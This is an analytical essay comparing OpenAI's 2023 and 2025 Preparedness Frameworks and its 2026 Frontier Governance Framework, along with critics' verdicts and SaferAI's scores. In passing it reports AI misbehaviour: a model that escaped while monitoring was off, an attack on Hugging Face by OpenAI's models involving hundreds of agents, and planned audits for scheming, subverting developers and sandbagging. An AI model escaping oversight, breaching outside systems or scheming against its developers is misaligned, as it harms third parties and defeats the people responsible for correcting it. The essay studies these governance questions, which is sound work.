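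OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside tests that give valid results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says such assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers could use that information to judge how serious a test was. The playbook is advice for the whole industry and doesn't commit OpenAI to having its models tested.

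### What OpenAI must publish

OpenAI planned for the Preparedness team to update the 2023 scorecard frequently. Reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within the company, with some redactions. The framework did not commit OpenAI to publishing the completed scorecard.

The 2025 framework includes such a promise. For "major deployments", OpenAI will publish:

- the scope of its testing
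- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category
- its reasons for deciding to release the model
- anything else about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive
- for a model beyond the High threshold, information about its safeguards.

OpenAI's duty to publish is now stricter on paper, because outsiders can complain if an item is missing. OpenAI's practice has changed less. In its April 2025 announcement, it said it would "continue to publish" its findings with each frontier model release, as it had done before.

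OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It also does not have to publish the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If SAG found a model's safeguards insufficient and the CEO released it anyway, OpenAI would have to publish reasons for the release but would not have to mention the disagreement.

The duty to publish also depends on a release. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish test results for a model it is holding back, although the public might learn more from a failed safety case than from a successful one. OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more than it had to. It announced that Astra might be Critical almost four weeks before the release, when the framework required no public statement.

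#### GPT-4.1 and "major deployments"

The announcement and the framework word the duty to publish differently. The difference matters for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier model.

That answer fits the announcement, in which OpenAI promises findings for each "frontier model release". It fits the framework less well, because the framework refers to "major deployments", which OpenAI doesn't define. A release could be major because the model is unusually capable or because many people will use it. GPT-4.1 is arguably major in the second sense, if SplxAI's researchers were right that many businesses would adopt it.

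The rest of the document favours OpenAI's reading, since there would be little point in publishing threshold results for a model that OpenAI had no duty to test. But readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that a model isn't covered. A short note with each uncovered release, explaining why the model had no plausible chance of reaching High, would largely solve this problem, but the framework doesn't require one.

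### What reaches the board

Under both frameworks, OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision and can do so without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI explains that SAG therefore can't "filibuster", or block a decision by failing to reach a recommendation. The wording goes further than that purpose requires, because it would also allow the CEO to decide before SAG had looked at the evidence. The board can reverse any decision. OpenAI kept these powers the same in 2025 but changed much of what surrounds them.

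| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports to the board | Monthly by default | None | Loosened |
| Documents on particular decisions | The board receives them without asking | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports | Loosened |
| Appointing SAG's members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership | Loosened |
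| Day-to-day work | A named Preparedness team | SAG works with "the safety organization leader" | Vaguer |
| Emergency drills | SAG calls for them, at least yearly as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" | Loosened |
| What employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits | Loosened |
| Reporting a breach | No provision | Any employee can report one, and OpenAI will investigate | Tightened |
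| Reviewing the framework | Frequent updates intended, no deadline | At least once a year | Tightened |

The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if it learns of the decision in time. Suppose SAG concludes on Monday that a model's safeguards are inadequate, the CEO disagrees on Tuesday, and the launch is set for Thursday. Under the 2023 framework, the SAG chair shared the case with the board when sending it to the CEO, so directors would have had it by Tuesday. Under the 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee might learn of the dispute through its general view of the process, or because a director asked. If it found out the following week, reversing the decision would mean withdrawing a product already in use.

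Directors now have to know what to ask for, which is hard when the people they oversee hold the information. OpenAI may still keep the committee fully informed, even though it isn't obliged to. The 2023 framework didn't guarantee a vigilant board either, since directors could have ignored the monthly reports, and the SAG chair, Leadership or the board could make them less frequent.

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote only that the committee "may" oversee its decisions, which doesn't restore the automatic sharing of documents.

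### Employees, complaints and the yearly review

The 2025 framework gives employees narrower access than the 2023 framework described. In 2023, OpenAI said that reports and decisions would be visible within the company, subject to redactions. Under the 2025 framework, staff may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation. They must first know that there is something to request, and someone else chooses what goes into the summary.

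The complaints route is an improvement, but OpenAI still judges complaints about itself. Any employee can use its Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the framework, and the company promises to track reports, investigate them appropriately and correct the problems it confirms. An employee who thought, as the Midas Project did, that GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment could have complained in February 2026, but OpenAI would have assessed the complaint using its own reading of the ambiguous clause.

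OpenAI also promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year, whereas the 2023 text set no deadline. The first review was due in April 2026. OpenAI hasn't published a new version since then, but that isn't a breach, because a review can end with no changes. It doesn't have to announce its reviews, so outsiders can't check whether it met the deadline.

### Safety drills

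Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI held drills to build staff "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to find out how well their planned responses held up under the pressures of its business and culture. For example, a drill might have started with a false report that a model was copying its weights to an outside server an hour before a big launch. Staff would have had to work out whom to call and who could stop the launch.

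When OpenAI dropped the drills in 2025, it said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Red-teaming is valuable, but it mostly tests the technology. For example, it can show that a monitor detects an escape without showing that anyone acts on the alert.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of early warnings, so people and procedures were part of the problem. A drill on escalating strange findings could have exposed that weakness in advance, but yearly drills might easily have rehearsed some other emergency.

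OpenAI's simulation of the July incident and the clearer escalation rules it has been writing partly serve the same purpose. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan that covers detection, investigation and reports to the authorities, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to rehearsing the plan.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team did most of the work: it ran the tests, kept the scorecard, forecast new risks, wrote the monthly report and could ask SAG for an urgent review. The 2025 framework doesn't name the team. Its only equivalent is "our team", which develops the evaluations.

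In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

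In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin also updated her article, but noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the new division of the work.

The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest, since both describe senior people in charge of separate subjects. They disagree about whether these people still make up a team, and outsiders can't settle that from a spokesperson's statement. In the first version, Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer is that one executive does, although a head of safety presumably has many other responsibilities.

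Other changes at OpenAI made the report easier to believe. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* listed three safety-related teams that the company had already closed: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* had reported the last of these closures, in which seven employees moved to other teams. Heidecke, who had led safety, had also recently left OpenAI, as had its ethics chief and its chief futurist, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Scandinaro stayed, and Adnkronos reported that he would concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves.

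None of this shows that OpenAI stopped doing the work, and it spent that August testing Astra. But the 2025 framework no longer required it to keep the team, so it could have closed the team overnight and still complied. Under the 2023 framework, it would have had to break its policy or amend it, and an amendment had to go through SAG with evidence for and against.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

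Outsiders can criticise OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework, but no regulator approved it. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, with regulators in mind. It is both the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of the safety and security framework that developers prepare under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

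OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents overlap but are not the same.

| Point | 2025 Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or grave injury of thousands | More than 50 deaths from a single incident |
| Economic harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than $1 billion from a single incident |
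| Risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models | Any with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Those that meet legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power |
| Outside experts | If OpenAI decides they are warranted | OpenAI "may" consult them |
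| Changes to the text | OpenAI reviews it yearly | OpenAI assesses it yearly and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s lower harm threshold brings back events that the 2025 definition of severe harm left out. A poisoning that killed 400 people would be well above that threshold. OpenAI doesn't have to add safeguards to less capable models as a result, because the framework's upper two capability tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The lower figure matters more when OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because OpenAI says it weighs the scale and probability of harm, and deaths in the hundreds now count.

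If OpenAI trained a small model to imitate a larger one, it might use too little computing power for the model to meet the legal definitions. The model could still come under the Preparedness Framework if it had a plausible chance of reaching High capability.

#### Harmful manipulation

The 2026 document covers influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Much of this had belonged to persuasion, a category OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. These topics probably returned because the European code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

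OpenAI hasn't written any tiers for persuasion. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks, as it did in 2025, that monitoring after release deals with these risks better than testing beforehand. So if a model reached the 2023 framework's High level for persuasion, OpenAI would have to consider the risk but would no longer have a fixed threshold at which it must hold the model back.

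#### What the law can enforce

California's law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The European code is voluntary, as CIO Dive points out, and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. The EU's AI Act is binding, and following the code is one way for a developer to show that it meets the Act's duties.

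These rules give outsiders obligations to enforce, which neither Preparedness Framework did. OpenAI must write a model report on its risk assessment for each covered model. California calls this a transparency report. For models under the European Act, OpenAI must update the report if its grounds for accepting the risk have materially weakened, and it decides every six months whether its most capable models need an update. It must also report certain serious safety incidents to the authorities. EU officials can examine technical documentation that OpenAI does not publish.

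The law is less helpful on the central question of how much risk is too much. OpenAI wrote the framework that California holds it to, and many of the promises in it are flexible. An attorney general could easily prove that OpenAI published a change log on day 45 instead of day 30, but would find it much harder to prove that the company accepted an unreasonable level of risk, because the framework leaves the acceptable level to OpenAI's "holistic judgment".

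Some of the strictest promises, the halt at Critical and the safeguards for large-scale internal use, appear only in the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project relied on that framework to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3-Codex. Three months later OpenAI named a different document as its framework under that law. It had an innocent reason, since the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover all the risks that the European code requires. The change may still make the older promises harder to enforce.

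It isn't certain whether the law also covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the new document that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and a prosecutor could argue that this brings the Preparedness Framework under the law. California's November suit against OpenAI rests on other laws, so it may not settle the question.

Neither the Californian framework nor the European summary commits OpenAI to the independent audits it promised in 2023. When the *Frontier Governance Framework* came out, CIO Dive reported that President Trump had just scrapped an order for voluntary federal reviews of AI models before release. It also reported that a bill in Illinois was awaiting the governor's signature. The bill would require third-party audits of model safety, which OpenAI had once offered voluntarily.

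## What did analysts who compared the two texts conclude overall?

OpenAI tightened some duties in 2025 and loosened others, so an overall verdict depends on which duties matter most. The published verdicts seem to conflict. Stein-Perlman called the 2025 framework both "clearly better" than the old one and "totally inadequate". Mowshowitz thought it felt "on net like a step backwards". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework guarantees no safety measures. OpenAI, however, announced "stronger requirements".

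Much of the disagreement among analysts goes away if one separates whether the 2025 framework is better or worse than the 2023 framework from whether it is good enough. A town that raises its flood wall from one metre to two has improved it, but the wall will still fail if floods reach three metres.

| Who | Direction: better or worse than in 2023? | Level: good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Better | No explicit claim |
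| Stein-Perlman | Better | No |
| Mowshowitz | Worse | No |
| Coggins and colleagues | Not examined | No |
| Goldman and Kahn | Reported that experts were split, and stressed the losses | Left to the people they quoted |

Every analyst in the table who judged whether the obligations were adequate concluded that they were not. The main disagreement is between Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, who both read the two texts closely, over whether the 2025 framework is better or worse than the 2023 one.

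### Early verdicts that rested on a few provisions

OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in practice. This claim covers only safeguards, not the framework as a whole. It is right about the evidence OpenAI must now gather for each safeguard, but doubtful about how much risk may remain, because the wording on that point became vaguer.

The rest of the announcement presents the changes as "targeted improvements". It puts the removal of persuasion under "Sharper capability categories" and the marginal risk clause under "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". The announcement doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped its promise of outside audits and its schedule of tests during training.

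The press reached the opposite conclusion on an equally narrow basis. Goldman and Kahn based their Fortune article on the removal of persuasion, the release of High models and the marginal risk clause. TechCrunch's *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) led with that clause and attributed it to the growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly.

Persuasion is the strongest of the three points, because OpenAI did give up a duty there. The point about High models compares a score that accounts for safeguards with a rating that doesn't. A line about adjusting requirements in OpenAI's announcement alarmed Fortune's experts, but the article leaves out the conditions listed in the next sentence. The article also omits large changes that tightened OpenAI's obligations, namely the new duty on internal use and the extra evidence required for safeguards,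 and one that loosened them, the loss of audits.

Some of the praise that Goldman and Kahn reported was also poorly supported. Several experts welcomed a stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, although OpenAI had just removed its threshold for that risk.

The people quoted in the article addressed different questions. Marcus criticized how OpenAI's commitments had changed, saying that the company had been "eroding everything they once promised". Bogen's remark that "voluntary commitments only go so far" was about how much such commitments can achieve, and it would have been just as true of the 2023 framework. Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, judged neither. He said that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

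### Why the two closest readers disagreed

Stein-Perlman called his overall view tentative and based it mainly on two improvements: the clearer link between tests and safeguards, and the new attention to misaligned models in internal use. He summarized the old framework as merely a promise to prevent misuse after release if a model turned out to be dangerous. He said the new one added misalignment and a couple of sentences on each of several ways to meet the standard.

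Stein-Perlman named only one clear loss in substance, which was that the old framework had said more about forecasting when a model would reach a threshold and preparing for it. He approved of dropping persuasion, though he was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive people, and he welcomed the Research Categories and the wide list of models to be tested. He called the marginal risk section "good". He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a reckless rival, but he preferred a promise to announce lower safeguards to no promise, and he thought the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Marcus, by contrast, compared the same clause with a policy that had no exceptions.

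Mowshowitz gave most weight to what OpenAI had stopped tracking. The losses he listed were persuasion, unknown unknowns, autonomy and replication as Tracked Categories, and the four-level scale. He credited the new version with better biology and chemistry thresholds, an explicit plan for High models, an early start on safeguards, and a duty to say publicly when a rival's conduct has led OpenAI to lower its own standards. He also thought it was great that OpenAI was being clear and consistent about its intentions.

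Mowshowitz had been much warmer about the first version. His 2023 review said that the framework "exceeded expectations" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made "real and costly commitments". But he added that neither company's document was adequate in its current form, and in 2025 he stood by essentially everything he had written. His verdict on adequacy therefore didn't change. His 2023 review compared the framework with what he had expected, while his 2025 review compared the new version with the 2023 one.

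Because the first review contained requests, it offers a rough test of the direction by his own standards:

| What Mowshowitz wanted in 2023 | What OpenAI did in 2025 | Closer to his wish? |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to publish test reports | Promised to publish results for major deployments | Yes |
| Cleaner thresholds for biological and chemical threats | Rewrote them, with his approval | Yes |
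| A Critical cyber clause that doesn't require exploits in "all software projects" | Changed it to "many" well-protected critical systems | Yes |
| Measurable levels for persuasion | Removed the category | No |
| Lower Critical thresholds for autonomy | Raised the one for AI research and removed the one for replication | No |
| A stop before a model becomes Critical | Made the halt begin when a model reaches Critical | No |
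| A veto for each of four groups | Left the final decision with the CEO | No change |

By this count, OpenAI moved towards his position on three points and away from it on three, so the change looks less like a step backwards than he makes it sound in his summary. But he didn't weigh the points equally. The three where OpenAI moved away concern models that could manipulate people, spread by themselves or speed up their own improvement, which are the dangers he fears most from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

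He thought the new framework suited what he called "medium-term" risks, meaning severe harm from somewhat better versions of today's models. He accepted that listing the routes to harm and addressing each in turn, as OpenAI does, could work for these models, but not for far more capable ones. He also objected to dividing the dangers into malicious users and misaligned models, because that leaves out simple mistakes and harm that arises when many AI systems interact. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026, in which hundreds of agents took part, lends some support to his concern about interacting systems.

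Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman disagreed partly about what matters. Mowshowitz counted the removal of persuasion and unknown unknowns as losses, while Stein-Perlman was content to see both go. They also differed on the new misalignment safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that having them at all improved the framework a great deal, though he considered some of the suggested methods poor. Mowshowitz focused on how they allow OpenAI to release a model that may be misaligned because the company believes it can contain it. He considered containment reasonable as one layer of defence but "madness" as the main plan.

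The analysts also disagree about how much the old promises were worth. Stein-Perlman believed that OpenAI had ignored its 2023 commitments to audits and to testing fine-tuned models, and hadn't taken its condition about alignment seriously. On that view, most of the cuts to the text made little practical difference. Mowshowitz also thought it "much better" to disclaim a commitment than to make one with no intention of keeping it, but he didn't dismiss the old commitments as Stein-Perlman did.

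How much to discount the 2023 promises depends on whether OpenAI was following them, and there is little public evidence about that. Stein-Perlman asserted, without presenting his evidence, that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning promise, and Adler couldn't tell whether the company was keeping it. Some discount seems right, especially for the audits, but discounting the promises completely would mean that dropping a policy never counts as weakening it if the company wasn't already following it.

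### How far short of good enough?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the level of safety required was that the framework doesn't set a standard of assurance for safeguards. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and he found the same gap in the capability thresholds. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices, but OpenAI didn't specify how many, and he pointed out that it might mean 0.01% of them or all of them. If ten million people had the basic technical background, a model would be High under the first reading once 1,000 of them could build a weapon with its help, and under the second only once all ten million could.

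He found a similar problem in testing. OpenAI treated its test results as a lower bound, but he thought a company also needs an upper bound, which it can get by adding a safety buffer for improvements that people will find later. For example, a score of 50 on some test might indicate High capability, and a new model might score 40. If better prompts and tools have typically added up to 15 points after a release, OpenAI should plan as though the model had scored 55.

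With a buffer of that kind, he would even allow some testing after release, because he thought a generous margin protects people better than a hurried test. He regarded delays as costly and usually unnecessary, and he thought OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to finish them before a launch. Few of the company's other critics would accept testing after release.

Misalignment worried him most. He thought the misuse of biological and cyber abilities was a relatively low-stakes problem when customers can only send requests to a model, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and OpenAI could then withdraw the model. A misaligned model might give no such warning, and OpenAI could meet its standard with the arguments he trusted least. His argument about misuse is the weaker of the two, since the first biological attack could itself be large. He partly conceded this in a footnote,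 doubting that records of past jailbreaks could show much about one sophisticated team attacking a new model.

In 2023, Mowshowitz asked OpenAI to let the Preparedness team, SAG, Leadership and the board each veto a risky release. He cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it. Neither framework grants these vetoes, so Mowshowitz called the 2025 framework a "trust us" document and added that OpenAI's leaders had not earned his trust. Stein-Perlman reached much the same conclusion and didn't expect SAG or the board to successfully oppose a decision. Both men noted that other companies' policies share many of these faults, but Mowshowitz didn't accept this as an excuse.

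#### What the framework demands, requests and allows

Coggins and colleagues turned the question of bindingness into a method. They borrowed it from affordance theory, the study of how the features of an object make some actions easier and others harder. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for instance, and a locked gate refuses entry. Their version, which the sociologist Jenny Davis and a colleague developed, has a small set of terms:

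- An object "requests" or "demands" that its user do something. The user can get around a request but can't get around a demand.
- It "encourages", "discourages" or "refuses" something the user already wants to do, and a refusal can't be evaded either.
- It "allows" an action if it neither pushes the user towards it nor gets in the way.

The analysts read the 2025 framework line by line and asked what each provision does for OpenAI Leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. To measure the framework's coverage, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature, sorted into 24 groups.

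The analysts reported that OpenAI requests evaluation of some of the risks in only three of the 24 risk groups and requires it for none. They also reported that the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capability and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones, since he appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), controls its resources, and can reject its advice or decide without it.

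The first result, on coverage, is right, although the gaps include discrimination, job losses and environmental damage, which OpenAI never meant this framework to cover. The finding that the framework demands nothing follows almost directly from the definitions. Coggins and colleagues argue partly that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which the CEO can disregard. That is true of every voluntary policy, so by this test no company could write a safety framework that demanded anything.

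The second result is harder to defend. The evidence for it is OpenAI's explanation for removing the Low and Medium levels. The 2025 framework does allow OpenAI to release a model below High without extra safeguards, but it doesn't encourage OpenAI to do so. The example given is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. The 2023 framework, with its explicit ceiling of Medium, was still in force then.

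The third result is their strongest, because the text states that OpenAI Leadership can decide without SAG. They add that the CEO co-leads the board committee that is supposed to oversee him, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which may not reflect its membership in 2025.

The authors acknowledge that they examined only one company's text and three decision-makers, and that they didn't systematically study how the framework interacts with laws or politics. They also didn't apply their method to the 2023 framework, so their conclusion describes the 2025 framework and doesn't measure change between the two. Most academic work on the subject likewise covers only one of the frameworks. They list four earlier studies that covered only the 2023 version, and one that included the 2025 version with a warning that it had come out too late for full treatment.

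The paper's method would probably have shown some change between the two texts. The 2023 framework called for persuasion tests, which would have counted towards two more of the 24 groups, disinformation and targeted manipulation, making roughly five groups in 2023 against three in 2025. Outside audits would have moved from "requests" to "allows". But the main conclusion would have been the same, because the CEO had the same powers in 2023 and the old framework was also a PDF. The paper therefore doesn't support a claim that OpenAI weakened its policy in 2025, and it doesn't contradict Stein-Perlman's view that the policy improved.

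### Reassessments since Astra

None of these analysts is known to have published a new comparison of the two texts since OpenAI rated Astra as Critical. The most important new judgement came from OpenAI, when it announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's position as that the document no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. This is a judgement about the adequacy of the 2025 framework, then in force, rather than about how it differed from the 2023 version. Both The Next Web and Axios wrote that most of the document dated from 2023, which overlooks how much OpenAI had replaced since then. Anyone relying on those reports might blame the 2023 rules for gaps that the company left in 2025, such as the missing standard for Critical safeguards.

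Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped that summer because the company had underestimated its abilities, according to The Next Web. Stein-Perlman's safety buffer is meant for this kind of error, and he had complained in 2025 that OpenAI hardly mentioned forecasting any more. The mistake also fits Mowshowitz's doubts about listing dangers in advance.

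OpenAI's costly partial pause in its work on Astra counts against the harshest readings. In 2025 Mowshowitz had seen no sign in the framework that OpenAI would take precautions that were bad for business. The pause may have been such a precaution, although a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems also had commercial reasons to be careful. It doesn't refute Coggins and colleagues' claim that the framework doesn't guarantee precautions, because OpenAI could still choose to take them. It also can't show whether the framework would constrain OpenAI's leaders if they wanted to ignore it, because in this case they chose to slow down.

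Mowshowitz returned to OpenAI's outside checks in November 2026, though he was reviewing a new arrangement and not the framework. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz again approved of the direction, and was glad that OpenAI was doing this with credible partners when nobody had forced it to. He again judged that it did not go far enough, because it fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

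Apollo's part of the pilot comes closest to Stein-Perlman's main worry. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details from its two public reports, but can't ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. The second and third claims depend on how models have behaved, which Stein-Perlman considers weak evidence about a model that might be scheming. To examine the first, Apollo will have access to training data and records, so it can look for causes of scheming that a model's good behaviour would hide.

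## What do rating organisations' scores show about the change?

Several organisations grade companies' safety policies with percentages or letters, but none is known to have graded both the 2023 and 2025 frameworks by the same criteria. The published scores either cover only the 2025 text or mix OpenAI's policy with its conduct, so they don't directly measure the change. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a list of three changes that SaferAI, a French non-profit specialising in risk management, says lowered OpenAI's score.

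### SaferAI's 33%

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI developers for SaferAI. OpenAI's 2025 framework scored 33%, one percentage point below Anthropic's policy, which scored highest. The median was 18%.

They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups that each count for a quarter of the total:

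| Group | What it covers | OpenAI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding dangers and working out how they lead to harm | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and testing | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company discloses | 35% | 20% |

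A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. In between, the raters could give only 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. They gave lower scores to commitments worded with "may" than to those worded with "will".

SaferAI's raters took each policy at face value and ignored all other documents, so a promise counted toward the score even if the company broke it. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI ignored its 2023 commitment to outside audits, that commitment would still have helped the 2023 framework's score.

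Low marks also don't necessarily result from anything OpenAI did in 2025. For example, the 2025 framework got 0% for lacking an executive risk officer, but the 2023 framework didn't have one either. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational, and even a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would get only 54%.

### Working one mark through

Stelling and colleagues list three changes since the 2023 text that lowered OpenAI's score: OpenAI stopped emphasising the search for "unknown unknowns", removed safety drills, and added the marginal risk clause. They don't say how many points these changes took off, but they publish their weights, so a reader can estimate the effect.

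The first of these, the search for unknown dangers, corresponds to a criterion on internal processes for finding unknown risks before release. That criterion makes up 70% of a subgroup, which makes up 20% of risk identification, which in turn makes up 25% of the total. The criterion therefore makes up 3.5% of a company's total score, so a perfect mark would add 3.5 points.

The 2025 framework scored 0% on this criterion. The 2023 framework would have scored higher, but probably not full marks, because the criterion also requires details of the team's time, resources and expertise. A score of 50% would have added 1.75 points to OpenAI's total, bringing it to about 35% and placing OpenAI above Anthropic.

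The same calculation works for other changes. The weights and 2025 marks in this table are SaferAI's, but the 2023 marks are guesses for illustration only.

| Change in 2025 | Weight in total | 2025 mark | Guessed 2023 mark | Effect on total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the search for unknown dangers | 3.50% | 0% | 50% | −1.8 |
| Added the marginal risk clause | 3.25% | 25% | 50% | −0.8 |
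| Made the halt start at Critical, not before | 3.25% | 50% | 75% | −0.8 |
| Dropped outside audits of capability tests | 2.50% | 50% | 75% | −0.6 |
| Dropped the testing schedule during training | 1.25% | 0% | 50% | −0.6 |
| Stopped naming a Preparedness team | 0.83% | 0% | 50% | −0.4 |
| Dropped safety drills | 0.83% | 10% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Listed example safeguards and security practices (two criteria) | 5.25% | 50% | 25% | +1.3 |
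| Gave a board committee an oversight role | 2.50% | 90% | 50% | +1.0 |
| Set out arguments for handling misaligned models | 1.46% | 50% | 10% | +0.6 |
| Promised to publish test results | 1.06% | 75% | 25% | +0.5 |

On these guesses, the 2023 framework would have scored roughly 35%, about two points more than the 2025 framework. But the gap depends on a few marks. If the raters had marked the old search, the old development rule and the old board provisions one step lower on their scale, the 2025 framework would score slightly higher than the 2023 one. If they had marked the same three one step higher, it would be almost four points behind. These are ordinary differences of judgement, and Stelling and colleagues say that reasonable evaluators might disagree about particular marks.

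SaferAI's list also omits four of the losses in the table, although OpenAI got 0% on two of the criteria concerned. Anthropic got full marks for stating how often it tests its models, both by time and by computing power, and OpenAI's 2023 rule about effective compute would have earned at least some of those marks. The list leaves out every change that raised the score, because it appears under the heading "Changes that lowered their scores" and SaferAI has no matching heading for gains. Its three items therefore don't assess the whole revision.

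### High marks for loosened duties

SaferAI's raters checked whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. They acknowledge that a company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. Most of OpenAI's changes to its thresholds therefore barely affect its total score. The 2025 framework shares the top mark, 50%, for describing its thresholds in words, which doesn't depend on whether a model now reaches the High threshold earlier or later.

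Several duties that OpenAI loosened also earned high marks:

- **The board.** OpenAI got 90%, the joint highest mark, for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. The raters quoted the sentence that gives the committee "visibility into processes". They had no reason to notice that the board used to get its information automatically.
- **Fine-tuned models.** OpenAI got 90%, again the highest mark, for how hard it pushes its models in tests. The criterion asks whether the tests match what likely attackers could do, and it gives two examples of a suitable model: one fine-tuned for the task, or one that doesn't refuse. The 2025 framework keeps the second and mostly drops the first, which was the change that Adler objected to.
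- **Persuasion.** OpenAI scored 63% for its coverage of known risks, against 43% for Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind was the only company that covered all four of the areas SaferAI suggests, including manipulation. Half of this mark depends on whether a company explains what it leaves out, and OpenAI's five criteria for Tracked Categories helped it there.

The coverage mark also seems to rest partly on a misreading. Stelling and colleagues praise OpenAI for splitting autonomy into "tracked subcategories" such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. These are Research Categories, which have no thresholds. (An appendix to the same paper gets this right.)

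The raters weren't fully consistent about competitors, either. They say the marginal risk clause lowered OpenAI's mark for justifying its safeguards against its thresholds, which was 25%. Google DeepMind's policy has a similar provision, but the raters lowered its mark for defining acceptable risk instead and gave it 50% on the criterion where OpenAI lost marks. Under that criterion, a company's case shouldn't depend on how much risk its competitors accept, so Google DeepMind should have lost marks on it too.

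SaferAI designed the rubric to show where twelve policies fall short of mature risk management, and gives reasons and suggestions for every mark. The rubric is much less suited to measuring how much one company's policy has changed.

### Why the 2024 ratings can't serve as the "before"

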